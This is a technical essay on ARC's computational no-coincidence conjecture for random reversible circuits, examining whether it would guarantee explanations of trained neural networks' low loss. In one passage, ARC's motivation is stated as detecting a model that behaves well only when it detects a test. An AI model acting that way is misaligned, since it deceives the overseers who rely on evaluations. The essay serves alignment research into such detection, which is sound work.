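# Would a no-coincidence conjecture for random circuits guarantee explanations of trained neural networks?

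## The conjecture about random circuits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. In February 2025 it published the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which is about circuits, a simple mathematical model of computation. Roughly, whenever a circuit has a property that would be far too unlikely to hold by chance among random circuits, the conjecture says that a short string exists that points a checking algorithm to the structure responsible. But developers train neural networks, which amounts to searching an enormous space of networks for one that performs well, so the results are not random in that sense. ARC wants to explain these trained networks, and it is far from obvious that a conjecture about random circuits guarantees anything about them.

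A Boolean circuit carries a string of bits (0s and 1s) along wires and through gates, each of which performs a small operation, such as AND, OR or NOT, on the bits that reach it. In a reversible circuit, every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so anyone who has the circuit's output can run the gates backwards to recover the input. A reversible circuit therefore permutes, or shuffles, the set of strings it acts on. Requiring reversibility loses little generality because, as *Two combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) notes, any ordinary circuit can be made reversible by using extra wires that start at 0, with overhead proportional to the circuit's size.

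A neural network is likewise a function made of many small steps, but its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers, determine what the steps do. The loss measures how badly the network performs on a set of examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. After enough changes, the loss is far below what random weights would give. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the post that introduced the conjecture, treats this low loss as a very surprising property that ought to have an explanation.

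### Gowers's principle

*What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) tries to explain why mathematicians are often confident of statements that nobody has proved. One of its examples is the digits of π. Almost everyone believes that each digit, and each longer sequence of digits, appears in π as often as it would in a random sequence, yet nobody can even rule out that every digit is a 0 or a 1 from some point on. Timothy Gowers argues that if the digits had a bias, there would have to be a reason for it, and that nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a clear bias in the first million digits, where there is none. The claim that a bias would need a reason rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason behind it.

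His evidence for the principle comes from mathematical experience. For instance, the number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth. Number theory explains this apparent coincidence. The number is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are tiny.

A reason in this sense need not be a proof. ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias, the tendency of primes with remainder 3 when divided by 4 to outnumber those with remainder 1. Mathematicians understand informally why this should happen, but the only proof ARC could cite in 2025 assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers also limits the principle to sufficiently natural statements, while ARC's version drops this restriction.

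In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, extends the principle to computation in general. He argues that the results of simulating billiard balls, or of trying a search algorithm on random puzzles, may be surprising at first, but that in essentially every case people have eventually worked out why they happen. He grants that machine learning is so far the major exception. Nobody can predict how often a current language model will solve a given type of maths problem by analysing its internals; the only way to find out is to run it and count. Christiano thinks networks differ from the older cases only in being far more complex. However, the past successes he cites come almost entirely from mathematics and physics.

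### The statement

Gowers's principle leaves open what counts as a coincidence and what counts as a reason. ARC's conjecture settles both for one kind of object. Take a reversible circuit C with 3n wires, so that it maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits, and let P(C) be the following property:

*No input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.*

The conjecture is that there exists a verifier V, an algorithm that reads a circuit C and a string π (no relation to the number) and then accepts or rejects. V has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of what it reads. The string π is the explanation, which ARC also calls advice. V must satisfy two clauses:

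- The acceptance clause: for every circuit C with property P, there is an explanation π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- The rejection clause: for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

Either clause is easy to satisfy alone, since a verifier that always accepts satisfies the first and one that always rejects satisfies the second. It is hard to satisfy both with a single V that works for circuits of every size. ARC suspects that π can be short, with a length nearly proportional to the circuit's size.

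ARC's random circuits have n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three and sends each group through a gate chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. ARC doubts that the details matter much, provided the circuit is deep enough to mix the bits well. Two-bit gates would not work, however, because the functions they produce are much too orderly to pass for random. Gay, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* that such gates generate only affine permutations, in which each output bit is the parity of some of the input bits, possibly flipped.

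The property P looks contrived, but ARC reached it after two simpler attempts. The first used ordinary circuits with one output bit and the property of always outputting 1. A verifier could then ignore π and run the circuit on a handful of random inputs. Random circuits of this kind also behave nothing like random functions. In some natural distributions most deep circuits compute a constant, so finding one that always outputs 1 is unsurprising. The second attempt used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property of never outputting all zeros. Testing random inputs is no longer enough in this version, because an all-zeros output may be too rare to find, but the circuits still behave unlike random functions. The current version uses reversible circuits, which cannot compute a constant because they only permute their inputs. ARC acknowledges that some clever verifier based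 on sampling might make this version trivial too, in which case it would revise the statement.

The figure of 99% matters a great deal: with 100% in its place the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a search problem with easily checked solutions has no solution, a short certificate can show as much, which Gowers calls an extraordinary consequence. (ARC's footnote on this point has a slip. The circuit it constructs has property P exactly when the original formula is unsatisfiable, where the footnote has "satisfiable".)

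### How unlikely the property is

Suppose that a random reversible circuit behaves like a permutation picked uniformly from all permutations of the 2^(3n) strings. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n free bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. Each has a probability of 2^(−n) of going to an output that ends in n zeros, and these events are close to independent. The probability that none of them happens is therefore about

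(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

With n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires, and 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of such cases is about 1,024. The probability that there are none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445).

The supposition is itself a conjecture. Gowers began the study of these random circuits in 1996, and *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) proves one of the stronger results about them. If the circuit's three-bit gates act only on neighbouring wires and its depth is roughly proportional to the number of wires times k², its outputs on any k inputs are almost indistinguishable from k different strings picked at random. If an older conjecture is right, near-randomness on any four inputs is enough to ensure that no efficient algorithm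 that can only query such a permutation can tell it from a random one. Even this would not yield the figure e^(−2^n), because P(C) depends on 2^(2n) inputs at once and no efficient algorithm can query that many.

The figure is wrong as a literal probability, as ARC acknowledges. The circuit that flips every bit has property P, since any input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones, and a random circuit has some chance of being that one. For n = 20, the recipe gives 400 layers of 20 gates, and there are fewer than 10^70,000 ways to choose the wiring and the gates. At least one of these flips every bit, with a first layer of NOTs and 399 layers of gates that do nothing. The true probability of P(C) is therefore above 10^(−70,000), whereas the chance estimate is about 10^(−455,000). If circuits had the property only by luck, the expected number with it in the entire collection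 would be below 10^(−385,000). So any circuit that has the property presumably has some feature that typical circuits lack, and the conjecture is that a string of polynomial length can always convey that feature.

This argument fails at n = 10. The 1,000 gates alone allow about 10^4,600 combinations, so even with a probability of 10^(−445), we should expect a great many circuits to have the property by chance. This doesn't undermine the conjecture, which concerns what happens as n grows. As it does, 2^n soon exceeds the size of the circuit, and for any fixed small n a verifier can try every input.

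This margin guards against coincidences, as naturalness does for Gowers. Among enough arbitrary statements, some unlikely ones will be true by luck, and ARC's conjecture covers every circuit with property P, however unnatural. Only the extreme improbability of P protects the conjecture from lucky exceptions. This protection is heuristic, since nobody can strictly rule out a large circuit that satisfies P for no reason. ARC therefore expects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning that those axioms could neither prove nor refute it.

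### Explanations and mechanistic estimates

For the circuit that flips every bit, an explanation could say that each of the last n wires passes through exactly one NOT gate. V can check that quickly, and it proves P(C). In other cases an explanation will fall short of a proof. ARC describes a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. Only 2^n different strings ending in n zeros can enter the scrambled part, and each has a probability of 2^(−n) of coming out with n zeros at the end, so the chance of P(C) rises from e^(−2^n) to about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property. Since it presumably has no quick way to distinguish those from the rest, the observation that the first n bits are unchanged should be enough for it to accept. V will then be wrong about most of these circuits, which the rejection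 clause allows because they are so rare among random ones.

So an explanation, in ARC's sense, is a string that an algorithm can check for good evidence of a surprising property. Humans need not be able to read it. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, envisages explanations of neural networks in some formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. The formal conjecture is weaker, since it requires only that some string make V accept. ARC concedes that a verifier might satisfy both clauses with strings that can't naturally be read as descriptions of structure.

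The interesting questions about a neural network are usually about how often or how much something happens, so ARC replaces the verifier with an estimator, which takes the network and an explanation as input and returns a number. ARC wants this number to be a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's structure rather than from averaging its outputs on random inputs. In ARC's example, a function on n-bit strings has returned 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, and the only available explanation is a crude argument that its average should be 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^n, because it counts the hundred known outputs but has no structural grounds for extrapolating from them to the other inputs. If the function really does always return 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator may return 1 only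 when given that explanation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives the working rule as never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like behaviour you have seen. The rule applies to a network's components as well as to the whole network. It allows randomness, so an estimator may pick at random which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusion from them about the other inputs.

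Knowledge of structure can make up for this caution, which looks like a disadvantage in the hundred-inputs example. Suppose that a network fails only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10^18 runs to find a failure. An estimator that uses this structure can measure the probability of each condition separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results. ARC's matching sampling principle concerns whether mechanistic estimators can keep up with sampling in general.

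ARC cares about explaining neural networks because a model can produce good results for bad reasons, for instance by behaving well only when it detects a test. An explanation of why the model does well might show whether a given good result came from the intended mechanism. ARC believes such explanations exist for trained networks because of the same intuition that underlies the conjecture, and it has said that a refutation might lead it to give up that belief and change its research direction.

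## What the conjecture would guarantee for a trained network

Suppose the conjecture is true and researchers have a verifier V that satisfies both clauses. ARC doubts that anyone could prove the conjecture from the standard axioms, but it thinks finding a specific V that probably works is realistic. ARC also has an argument that a trained neural network has an explanation, but this argument rests on Gowers's general principle, not on the formal conjecture. We therefore have to infer from the conjecture's two clauses what it implies for the network.

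### A trained circuit with property P

Only the conjecture's rejection clause is about random circuits. The acceptance clause covers every circuit with property P, whether an engineer designed it or gradient descent produced it. A trained circuit with P would therefore have a polynomial-length explanation that V accepts.

Neural networks are not reversible circuits on 3n wires, but a developer can convert one into the other. ARC uses a similar conversion, for ordinary circuits, to show that P is hard to decide. Let F be an ordinary circuit that runs the network on an input x and outputs 1 exactly when the network does something forbidden. The reversible circuit C then works as follows:

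1. The first 2n wires carry x and some padding. The last n wires, which start at 0 on every input that matters for P, serve as scratch space. The developer chooses n large enough for all of F's intermediate results to fit there.
2. C computes F(x) in the scratch space.
3. If F(x) = 0, C flips one scratch wire that it has not yet used.
4. C runs the gates of step 2 backwards, which returns all the other scratch wires to 0.

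The output ends in n zeros exactly when F(x) = 1. So C has property P exactly when the network does nothing forbidden on any input, and in that case the conjecture guarantees an explanation that V accepts.

This is a real guarantee about trained networks, but P is all or nothing. If the network misbehaves on a single input out of 10^18, C lacks P and the acceptance clause no longer applies, although a developer would still want to know why failures are so rare. There are further gaps between what the conjecture provides and what ARC wants:

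| | In the conjecture | For a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Property | P, which a single input can break | Low loss, which sampling can check |
| Guard against empty explanations | V rejects 99% of random circuits | None, since V may accept every converted network |
| Length of the explanation | Any fixed power of the circuit's size | Roughly the size of the network |
| Access to the explanation | It exists | Someone has to find it at an affordable cost |

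### Low loss and sampling

The property that ARC finds surprising in a trained network is its low loss on the training set. Unlike P, this is easy to check. The training set is finite, so a verifier can run the network on all of it and compute the loss exactly, without an explanation. It can estimate the average loss over a larger set of inputs by sampling. ARC abandoned its first version of the conjecture, about circuits that always output 1, because a verifier could also check that property without an explanation.

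A formal conjecture about low average loss would still not be interesting, because V can satisfy it by testing the network on a list of inputs. Using the same inputs for every network is not enough, since the acceptance clause also covers a network that does badly on exactly those inputs and well everywhere else. A standard trick from complexity theory solves this by letting π change the inputs. Suppose that inputs are strings of d bits, that the loss on each lies between 0 and 1, and that the property is an average loss of at most 0.2, while nearly all random networks average at least 0.4. V starts with a fixed list of 25d test inputs and reads π as a string of d bits. It flips the bits of every test input wherever π has a 1, runs the network on the results, and accepts if their average loss is at most 0.2.

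The loss on the shifted list, averaged over all strings π, equals the network's true average loss. If the true average is at most 0.2, some π must therefore give a loss of at most 0.2, so the acceptance clause holds. If the true average is at least 0.4, then for any one π, a randomly drawn list gives an average loss of 0.2 or less with probability at most e^(−2d), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. There are 2^d strings, so the probability that any of them gives such a low loss is below e^(−1.3d). Almost any list will therefore make V reject nearly all random networks, whatever π is supplied.

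So the analogous conjecture for low loss is true in this setting, given a good list for each input length. The result is disappointing, though, because the accepted string only specifies how V should shift some test inputs and contains no information about how the network works. The same approach doesn't work for property P because violations are too rare to find by sampling. In a typical random circuit, only about one in 2^n of the inputs that end in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. With n = 100, finding one would take around 10^30 tries.

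ARC wants to know why a network's loss is low, and does not need help checking that it is low. In its work on the matching sampling principle, ARC says that sampling only lets us infer that some reason exists, whereas producing a mechanistic estimate involves finding it. The conjecture does not require V to find the reason, because V may reach its verdict by any method that is fast enough.

Low loss alone also does not rule out luck in the way that P does. For large n, the estimated chance of P is so small that we should not expect even one circuit of a given size to satisfy it by luck. Random guessing would get a billion yes-or-no labels right with a probability of only 2^(−1 billion), but a network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. If each setting behaved like a fresh set of guesses, about 2^(15 billion) of them would fit every label by luck. Real networks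 are not random guessers, and a larger training set would lower this number.

### A verifier that accepts every converted network

The rejection clause stops V from accepting everything, but it restricts V only on random circuits. Suppose V satisfies both clauses, and let V′ be a verifier that first checks whether the circuit has the layout produced by the conversion above: a series of layers, a step that flips one wire, and then the same layers undone in reverse order. If it does, V′ accepts regardless of π. Otherwise, V′ runs V.

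V′ satisfies the acceptance clause because it accepts whenever V does. If V's error rate is below the 1% allowed, V′ also satisfies the rejection clause, because random circuits almost never have this mirror-image layout. With n = 20, ARC's random circuits have 8,000 gates, and nearly half of them would have to undo particular gates in the other half. Each has a 1 in 40,320 chance of doing so, so the whole layout has a probability below 10^(−18,000).

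Yet V′ accepts every converted network, including one that misbehaves on every input, so its acceptance is no evidence about any of them. A verifier that distinguishes between networks much better may also satisfy the conjecture, but the conjecture could be true without one.

ARC's random circuits all have exactly n² layers, so an even cruder verifier could accept every circuit with any other number of layers without violating the rejection clause. ARC offered its recipe for random circuits only to be concrete, and could easily require n² layers in both clauses. But that would not rule out V′, since a developer can pad a converted network to n² layers with gates that do nothing.

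A verifier designed in good faith could behave much like V′. V already has to accept circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest, most of which lack P, because that structure alone makes P unsurprising. The mirror-image layout has a similar effect, because in a circuit with this layout P depends only on whether F always outputs 0. As ARC found with its first version of the conjecture, most deep ordinary circuits in some natural distributions compute a constant, so an F that always outputs 0 need not be surprising. Relative to random reversible circuits, the fact that a circuit is a converted network may already be most of the explanation for P.

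A stricter rejection clause that let V accept only an exponentially small fraction of random circuits would still not rule out V′. At n = 20, an allowance of 2^(−n) is about one in a million, whereas V′ needs less than one in 10^(18,000). Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's post on the conjecture, calls the figure of 99% a somewhat lazy choice and suspects that the stricter clause would also work. His intuition is that the fewer random circuits V may accept, the more thoroughly it has to check that a circuit's structure could produce P.

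Shrinking the allowance much further brings back the problem with requiring 100%. There are fewer than 10^(70,000) random circuits at n = 20, so an allowance of 10^(−70,000) would permit no mistakes. The post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of it. Neyman replied that if V's running time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the allowance, one could make ε small enough to eliminate all mistakes. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, and he doubted that anyone could show this easily.

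Replacing circuits with neural networks does not solve the problem either if the networks are still random. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose such a version and are agnostic about whether it is true. Their networks have n inputs, n outputs and random weights, and the surprising property is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. A verifier for this conjecture must reject 99% of random networks. It could still accept any network whose weights don't look randomly drawn, which may well include trained networks.

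Dunbar and Aaronson's statement also needs a small repair. Each of the 2^n such inputs has a probability of 2^(−n) of giving an all-negative output, so the expected number of all-negative outputs is exactly 1. If the outputs are nearly independent, as they intend, about 37% of random networks have none, so no verifier can accept all of those networks and reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only the first n/2 outputs to be negative would fix this, since the expected number would rise to 2^(n/2) and the chance of having none would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

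### Length and findability

Even an informative explanation might be too long to use. The conjecture requires only that the explanation's length grow polynomially with the size of the circuit, which sets no limit for any particular network. If the length grew as the square of the size, a network with a trillion weights could need an explanation of 10^24 symbols, and the conjecture would also allow the cube or the tenth power. V's running time is likewise only required to be polynomial, so checking an explanation could take too long to be practical.

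It would help a great deal if, as ARC guesses, the explanation's length is nearly proportional to the circuit's size. But that size is measured in gates, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand of them, so a network that uses each of its trillion weights once would become a circuit with around 10^15 gates. The matching sampling principle is stricter, since it limits the explanation's length to a constant multiple of the number of weights. ARC's practical reason for this limit is that it wants to learn the explanation alongside the network, so it needs to update both about equally fast. ARC also argues that an object with much more non-redundant structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence. This second argument relies on the no-coincidence principle, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts the principle.

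A short explanation may also be impossible to find. The acceptance clause guarantees that a suitable π exists for each circuit with P, but it provides no method for producing one. Trying every string is infeasible, since there are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. V can check a candidate quickly, but that does not mean a suitable one can be found quickly. For example, someone who sees only the product of two large primes has no known fast way to recover them on an ordinary computer, even though the person who multiplied them knows the factors. A circuit might have P because its designer built in a secret of this kind. Its explanation would then be short and easy to check, but anyone who had only the finished circuit would have no practical way to find it.

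The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers the version of its matching sampling principle without findability the cleanest in theory, but says that merely knowing an explanation exists is not very useful. It describes finding explanations as a search problem that would be well posed once "explanation" had a formal definition, and says there is a plausible argument that the search is tractable. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical LessWrong post, is less hopeful. It considers an algorithm that builds an explanation bit by bit with a fixed amount of computation, and so must choose which parts of the network's behaviour to work on. The post calls this choice crucial for explaining anything interesting, and extremely hard.

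### ARC's argument for trained networks

The gaps above limit what follows from the formal conjecture. They do not refute ARC's belief that trained networks have explanations, because ARC derives that belief from the more general view that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random network.
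2. This difference is too large to be due to chance.
3. Facts too surprising to be due to chance have reasons.
4. So something in the network's structure explains its low loss.

The conjecture applies step 3 to reversible circuits, where ARC can state it precisely. The conjecture and the claim about trained networks are both instances of the general view, but neither implies the other. A proof of the conjecture would be some evidence for the general view, and so indirect evidence that trained networks have explanations. ARC says it formalised the principle partly to explain its view more concretely. Some researchers it had talked to shared the intuition and others did not, and ARC found it difficult to argue about whether such an informal statement is true.

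Michael Winer's 2026 account of the research at ARC applies step 3 directly to networks. He writes that if a network's behaviour is many standard deviations away from an estimate that works for random networks, there must be a structural reason. He compares this to two other hypothetical surprises: discovering that there are only finitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), and discovering that a random reversible circuit leaves every input unchanged. He claims that when a simple estimate fails, a more sophisticated argument can account for the failure.

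So far there is little evidence for this in the cases that matter most. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and feeding it into an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The most direct evidence about circuits comes from experiments Neyman mentions in a comment. ARC looked at small reversible circuits drawn at random from those that have P, and their structure made it obvious why they had it. Like trained networks, these circuits were selected for a property, but a uniform draw favours the most common kind of structure, while gradient descent favours whatever kind it can reach in small steps. Neyman also acknowledges that larger circuits may behave differently.

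### If the conjecture is false

Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is true and someone has an accurate verifier, that would be evidence that rare behaviours produce detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, they think that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models.

The second claim seems too strong. The conjecture would be false if every verifier that satisfies the rejection clause missed some circuits with P. Those circuits could be extremely rare, and gradient descent might never find them. For example, a refutation that built such circuits with cryptography would be weak evidence about networks that nobody had tried to disguise. A refutation whose circuits came from ordinary training would be much more worrying.

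ARC has said that a refutation might make it change its research direction, unless the refutation merely exploits a mistake in the conjecture's wording. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason, such as a clever verifier based on sampling, than false for an unsatisfying reason. But according to Neyman, many theoretical computer scientists outside ARC think it is false.

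ARC's informal argument also has a gap between steps 3 and 4. The obvious reason a trained network has low loss is that gradient descent searched for it. This explains why the developer ended up with a low-loss network, but not how the network achieves the low loss, and a search can succeed without any structure to find. Someone who draws a million random networks and keeps the best one will have a network with one-in-a-million performance, perhaps by luck alone. Gradient descent is a far more powerful search. How surprising a trained network's loss is therefore depends on how much selection produced the network and on which networks one compares it with.

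## What could replace "random" for a trained network

A guarantee about random networks can apply to trained ones, even though training does not sample at random, as long as training does not make any network much more likely than random sampling would.

Suppose that some failure has probability δ when we draw a network from the baseline distribution, meaning the distribution that we count as random. The failure might be that V accepts a network that lacks the property in question. Suppose also that training makes no network more than 2^k times as likely as the baseline does. If we add up the probabilities of all the networks on which the failure occurs, each has grown by a factor of at most 2^k, so

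probability of failure after training ≤ 2^k · δ.

The number k measures the bits of selection that training applies. Drawing N networks and keeping the best applies at most log₂ N bits, because each network has N chances to be drawn instead of one.

The rejection clause allows δ to be 1%. The bound on the probability that V wrongly accepts the best of 100 random networks is then 100 × 1% = 100%, which rules nothing out. The true probability is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) if the 1% of networks that V wrongly accepts are also the 1% with the lowest loss. Some overlap is quite likely, because V accepts circuits whose structure could produce the property, and networks with such structure may well perform best.

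Gradient descent is much more selective than this. Suppose that a fraction q of random networks reach a certain loss, and that gradient descent always reaches it. The bound then implies that 1 ≤ 2^k · q, so k is at least log₂(1/q). The bound is therefore useless for trained networks unless the fraction of random networks on which V makes mistakes is smaller than q.

Trial and error could not produce that much selection. Even if testing a network took only one arithmetic operation, a training run of 10^26 operations could test only 10^26 networks, which amounts to 86 bits of selection. Gradient descent can select more than this only because the loss depends on the weights in a regular way, so the slope at one point indicates where to find better points nearby. This is some reason to think luck accounts for little of a trained network's performance, although it doesn't follow that the performance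 has a short explanation.

### Making V's mistakes rarer

A smaller δ would allow more selection. De Bona's post on amplifying the conjecture describes a way to shrink δ step by step.

De Bona starts from a slightly weaker conjecture, in which V must reject 99% of the random circuits that lack P. A circuit is a false alarm if it lacks P but V accepts it with some explanation. An input that violates P and an explanation that V accepts together prove that a circuit is a false alarm, and this proof is easy to check. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm can translate any question whose yes answers have easily checked proofs into a question of this form. In particular, an efficient translation f turns each circuit C into another reversible circuit f(C), which lacks P exactly when C is a false alarm.

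The improved verifier takes two explanations, one for C and one for f(C), and accepts C only if V accepts both circuits. If C has P, it is not a false alarm, so f(C) also has P and V accepts both, which means the acceptance clause still holds. If C is a false alarm, f(C) lacks P, so V may reject f(C) even if it accepts C. The improved verifier therefore makes no mistakes that V doesn't already make, and it may avoid some of them.

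To ensure that it avoids enough of them, De Bona must also assume a fixed fraction r such that, in every round, some translation lets the current verifier reject at least a fraction r of the translated false alarms. After m rounds, the rate of false alarms is at most 1% × (1 − r)^m. With r = 1/2, each round at least halves δ, which offsets one more bit of selection.

De Bona finds the assumption reasonable but notes that it could fail if the translation preserves the structure in the false alarms that causes V's errors. De Bona suggests translating first into another NP-complete problem, such as SAT (deciding whether a logical formula can be made true), which would probably remove that structure.

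However, the most obvious translation, the conversion from the previous section, doesn't work for every verifier. It would give every translated circuit the mirror-image layout that V′ always accepts. If we started from V′, the second check would never reject anything and δ would stay at 1%. This doesn't refute the assumption, because a cleverer translation could disguise the layout. But the assumption requires a translation whose results V has no general rule for accepting.

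Amplification also increases the verifier's running time, because each translation enlarges the circuit. If a translation squares the circuit's size, each round doubles the exponent in the running time. Ten rounds would turn a running time proportional to the square of the circuit's size into one proportional to its 2,048th power. For any fixed k the running time is still polynomial, so the amplified conjecture formally covers any fixed amount of selection. But the amount of selection in training presumably grows with the size of the network and the difficulty of the task.

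The stricter allowance of 2^(−n), which Neyman thinks would also work, would help only a little. At n = 20, the best of 10,000 random circuits would have a less than 1% chance of being a false alarm. But converted networks have the mirror-image layout, which is so rare among random circuits that producing only converted networks applies nearly 60,000 bits of selection, even without training.

### Selection and improbability

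The same arithmetic determines whether a property is surprising. Jacob Hilton of ARC makes this point in reply to a commenter who objects that many mathematical facts are arbitrary and have no explanation. If it takes 10 bits to specify a case, there are 1,024 cases, so something with a 1% chance should happen in about ten of them, and we shouldn't expect a reason for those ten. Under Hilton's version of the no-coincidence principle, we should expect a reason only when someone has used n bits of selection to find a coincidence whose probability is far below 2^(−n).

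ARC chose property P to pass this test by a wide margin. At n = 20, specifying a circuit takes at most about 232,500 bits, while the estimated chance of P corresponds to about 1.5 million bits.

An earlier test case from ARC has the same design. It uses graphs with three groups of n points, where each of the 3n² possible links between groups is present with probability about 1/√n. The number of triangles averages about n^1.5, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75. ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some small ε > 0, which is more than n standard deviations above the average. If the count followed a bell curve, such an excess would be so unlikely that we should not expect it in any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs. The no-coincidence principle turned out to be true in this setting, with a verifier that runs in linear time,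 but ARC considered the setting too simple for the result to be interesting.

Low loss has no such margin if we measure selection by k. Training that reliably achieves low loss applies at least log₂(1/q) bits of selection, the number needed to account for a property of probability q. Low loss can still be surprising if we instead count the bits needed to specify the network. Given the data, the training code and the seed specify it, and we arguably don't need to count the data because they define the loss. If the code and seed take b bits and q is far smaller than 2⁻ᵇ, then low loss should have a reason under Hilton's criterion.

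So whether low loss is a coincidence depends on what we compare the network with. There are at least four candidates for the baseline:

| Baseline | A network is surprising if it... | What the baseline misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised networks | does something that random networks almost never do, such as reach low loss | Which of its many unusual features matter |
| Random networks with low loss | behaves unlike most networks with the same loss | Why the loss is low |
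| Networks from the same training with other seeds | differs from what the training usually produces | Whatever the training always produces |
| Draws from a distribution with a short, fast description | differs from typical draws | How to find the description |

### Randomly initialised networks

A network with random weights is the closest analogue of a random circuit. But to estimate the probability of a property the way ARC did for P, we need the network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when this is true of very wide networks with random weights. It depends on the activation function σ, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input.

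Suppose that two inputs to the network produce signals with correlation c at some layer. With suitably scaled random weights, their correlation at the next layer is

C(c) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where E denotes an average, z follows a standard bell curve, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation c. For unrelated signals, with c = 0, this equals the square of σ's average divided by the average of σ². The signals therefore stay unrelated only if σ averages zero over the bell curve.

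The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers alone, fails this condition because its output is never negative and averages about 0.4. Two unrelated signals have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. A very deep random ReLU network thus gives almost the same n numbers for every input, much like the deep random circuits that compute a constant. The chance that these numbers are all negative is only about 2^(−n), so it is unsurprising that almost every such network has Dunbar and Aaronson's property of never giving an all-negative output.

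Subtracting 0.4 from ReLU's output solves the problem, because each layer then multiplies small correlations by about 0.73 and they soon become negligible. Tanh, which is S-shaped, needs no correction because its positive and negative values cancel out. Dunbar and Aaronson show that, for any nonlinear activation function, correlations fade in this way if and only if the function's average output is zero. Their result holds within an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width.

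For networks of polynomial width, the theorem shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, which is weaker than the exponentially small dependence known for random reversible circuits of polynomial size. The property involves 2^n outputs at once, so small dependences could add up. The theorem also excludes inputs that are multiples of each other, but the conjecture's inputs are all strings of 1s and −1s, which come in opposite pairs x and −x. A tanh network without bias terms gives exactly opposite outputs for each pair. This does little harm, since it leaves the expected number of all-negative outputs unchanged.

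Dunbar and Aaronson chose networks that behave like random functions as their baseline because this makes improbability easy to calculate. But random networks with ordinary ReLU activations are biased towards simple functions, so low loss on a simple task may be much more common among them than among random functions.

The other difficulty is that a trained network is extremely unusual by this standard. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely randomly initialised weights are to give nearly the same predictions as the trained model for Pythia 31M, a small language model. "Nearly the same" means within 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. The estimate is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits.

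This number is very uncertain. Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and move in random directions until the predictions change too much, then use the distances moved to calculate the volume of the region where the predictions stay similar. Most of that volume lies in a few directions in which the region extends very far, and a random sample of directions nearly always misses them. The simplest version therefore tends to give probabilities that are millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improved it by favouring directions in which the model's behaviour changes slowly, but they don't know how close the result is to the truth. The estimate also covers only networks that behave like this one. Networks that achieve the same loss in any way could be far more common.

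Even so, nearly everything about a trained network is surprising by this standard, from its loss to the sizes of its weights. A verifier can easily distinguish a trained network from a random one without learning why the loss is low.

### Random networks with low loss

We could avoid this by comparing the trained network with random networks that perform equally well. To sample these, we would draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the networks whose training loss is below some threshold. In practice this would take far too long, but the resulting distribution is well defined. In Bayesian terms, it is the initial distribution conditioned on the network fitting the data.

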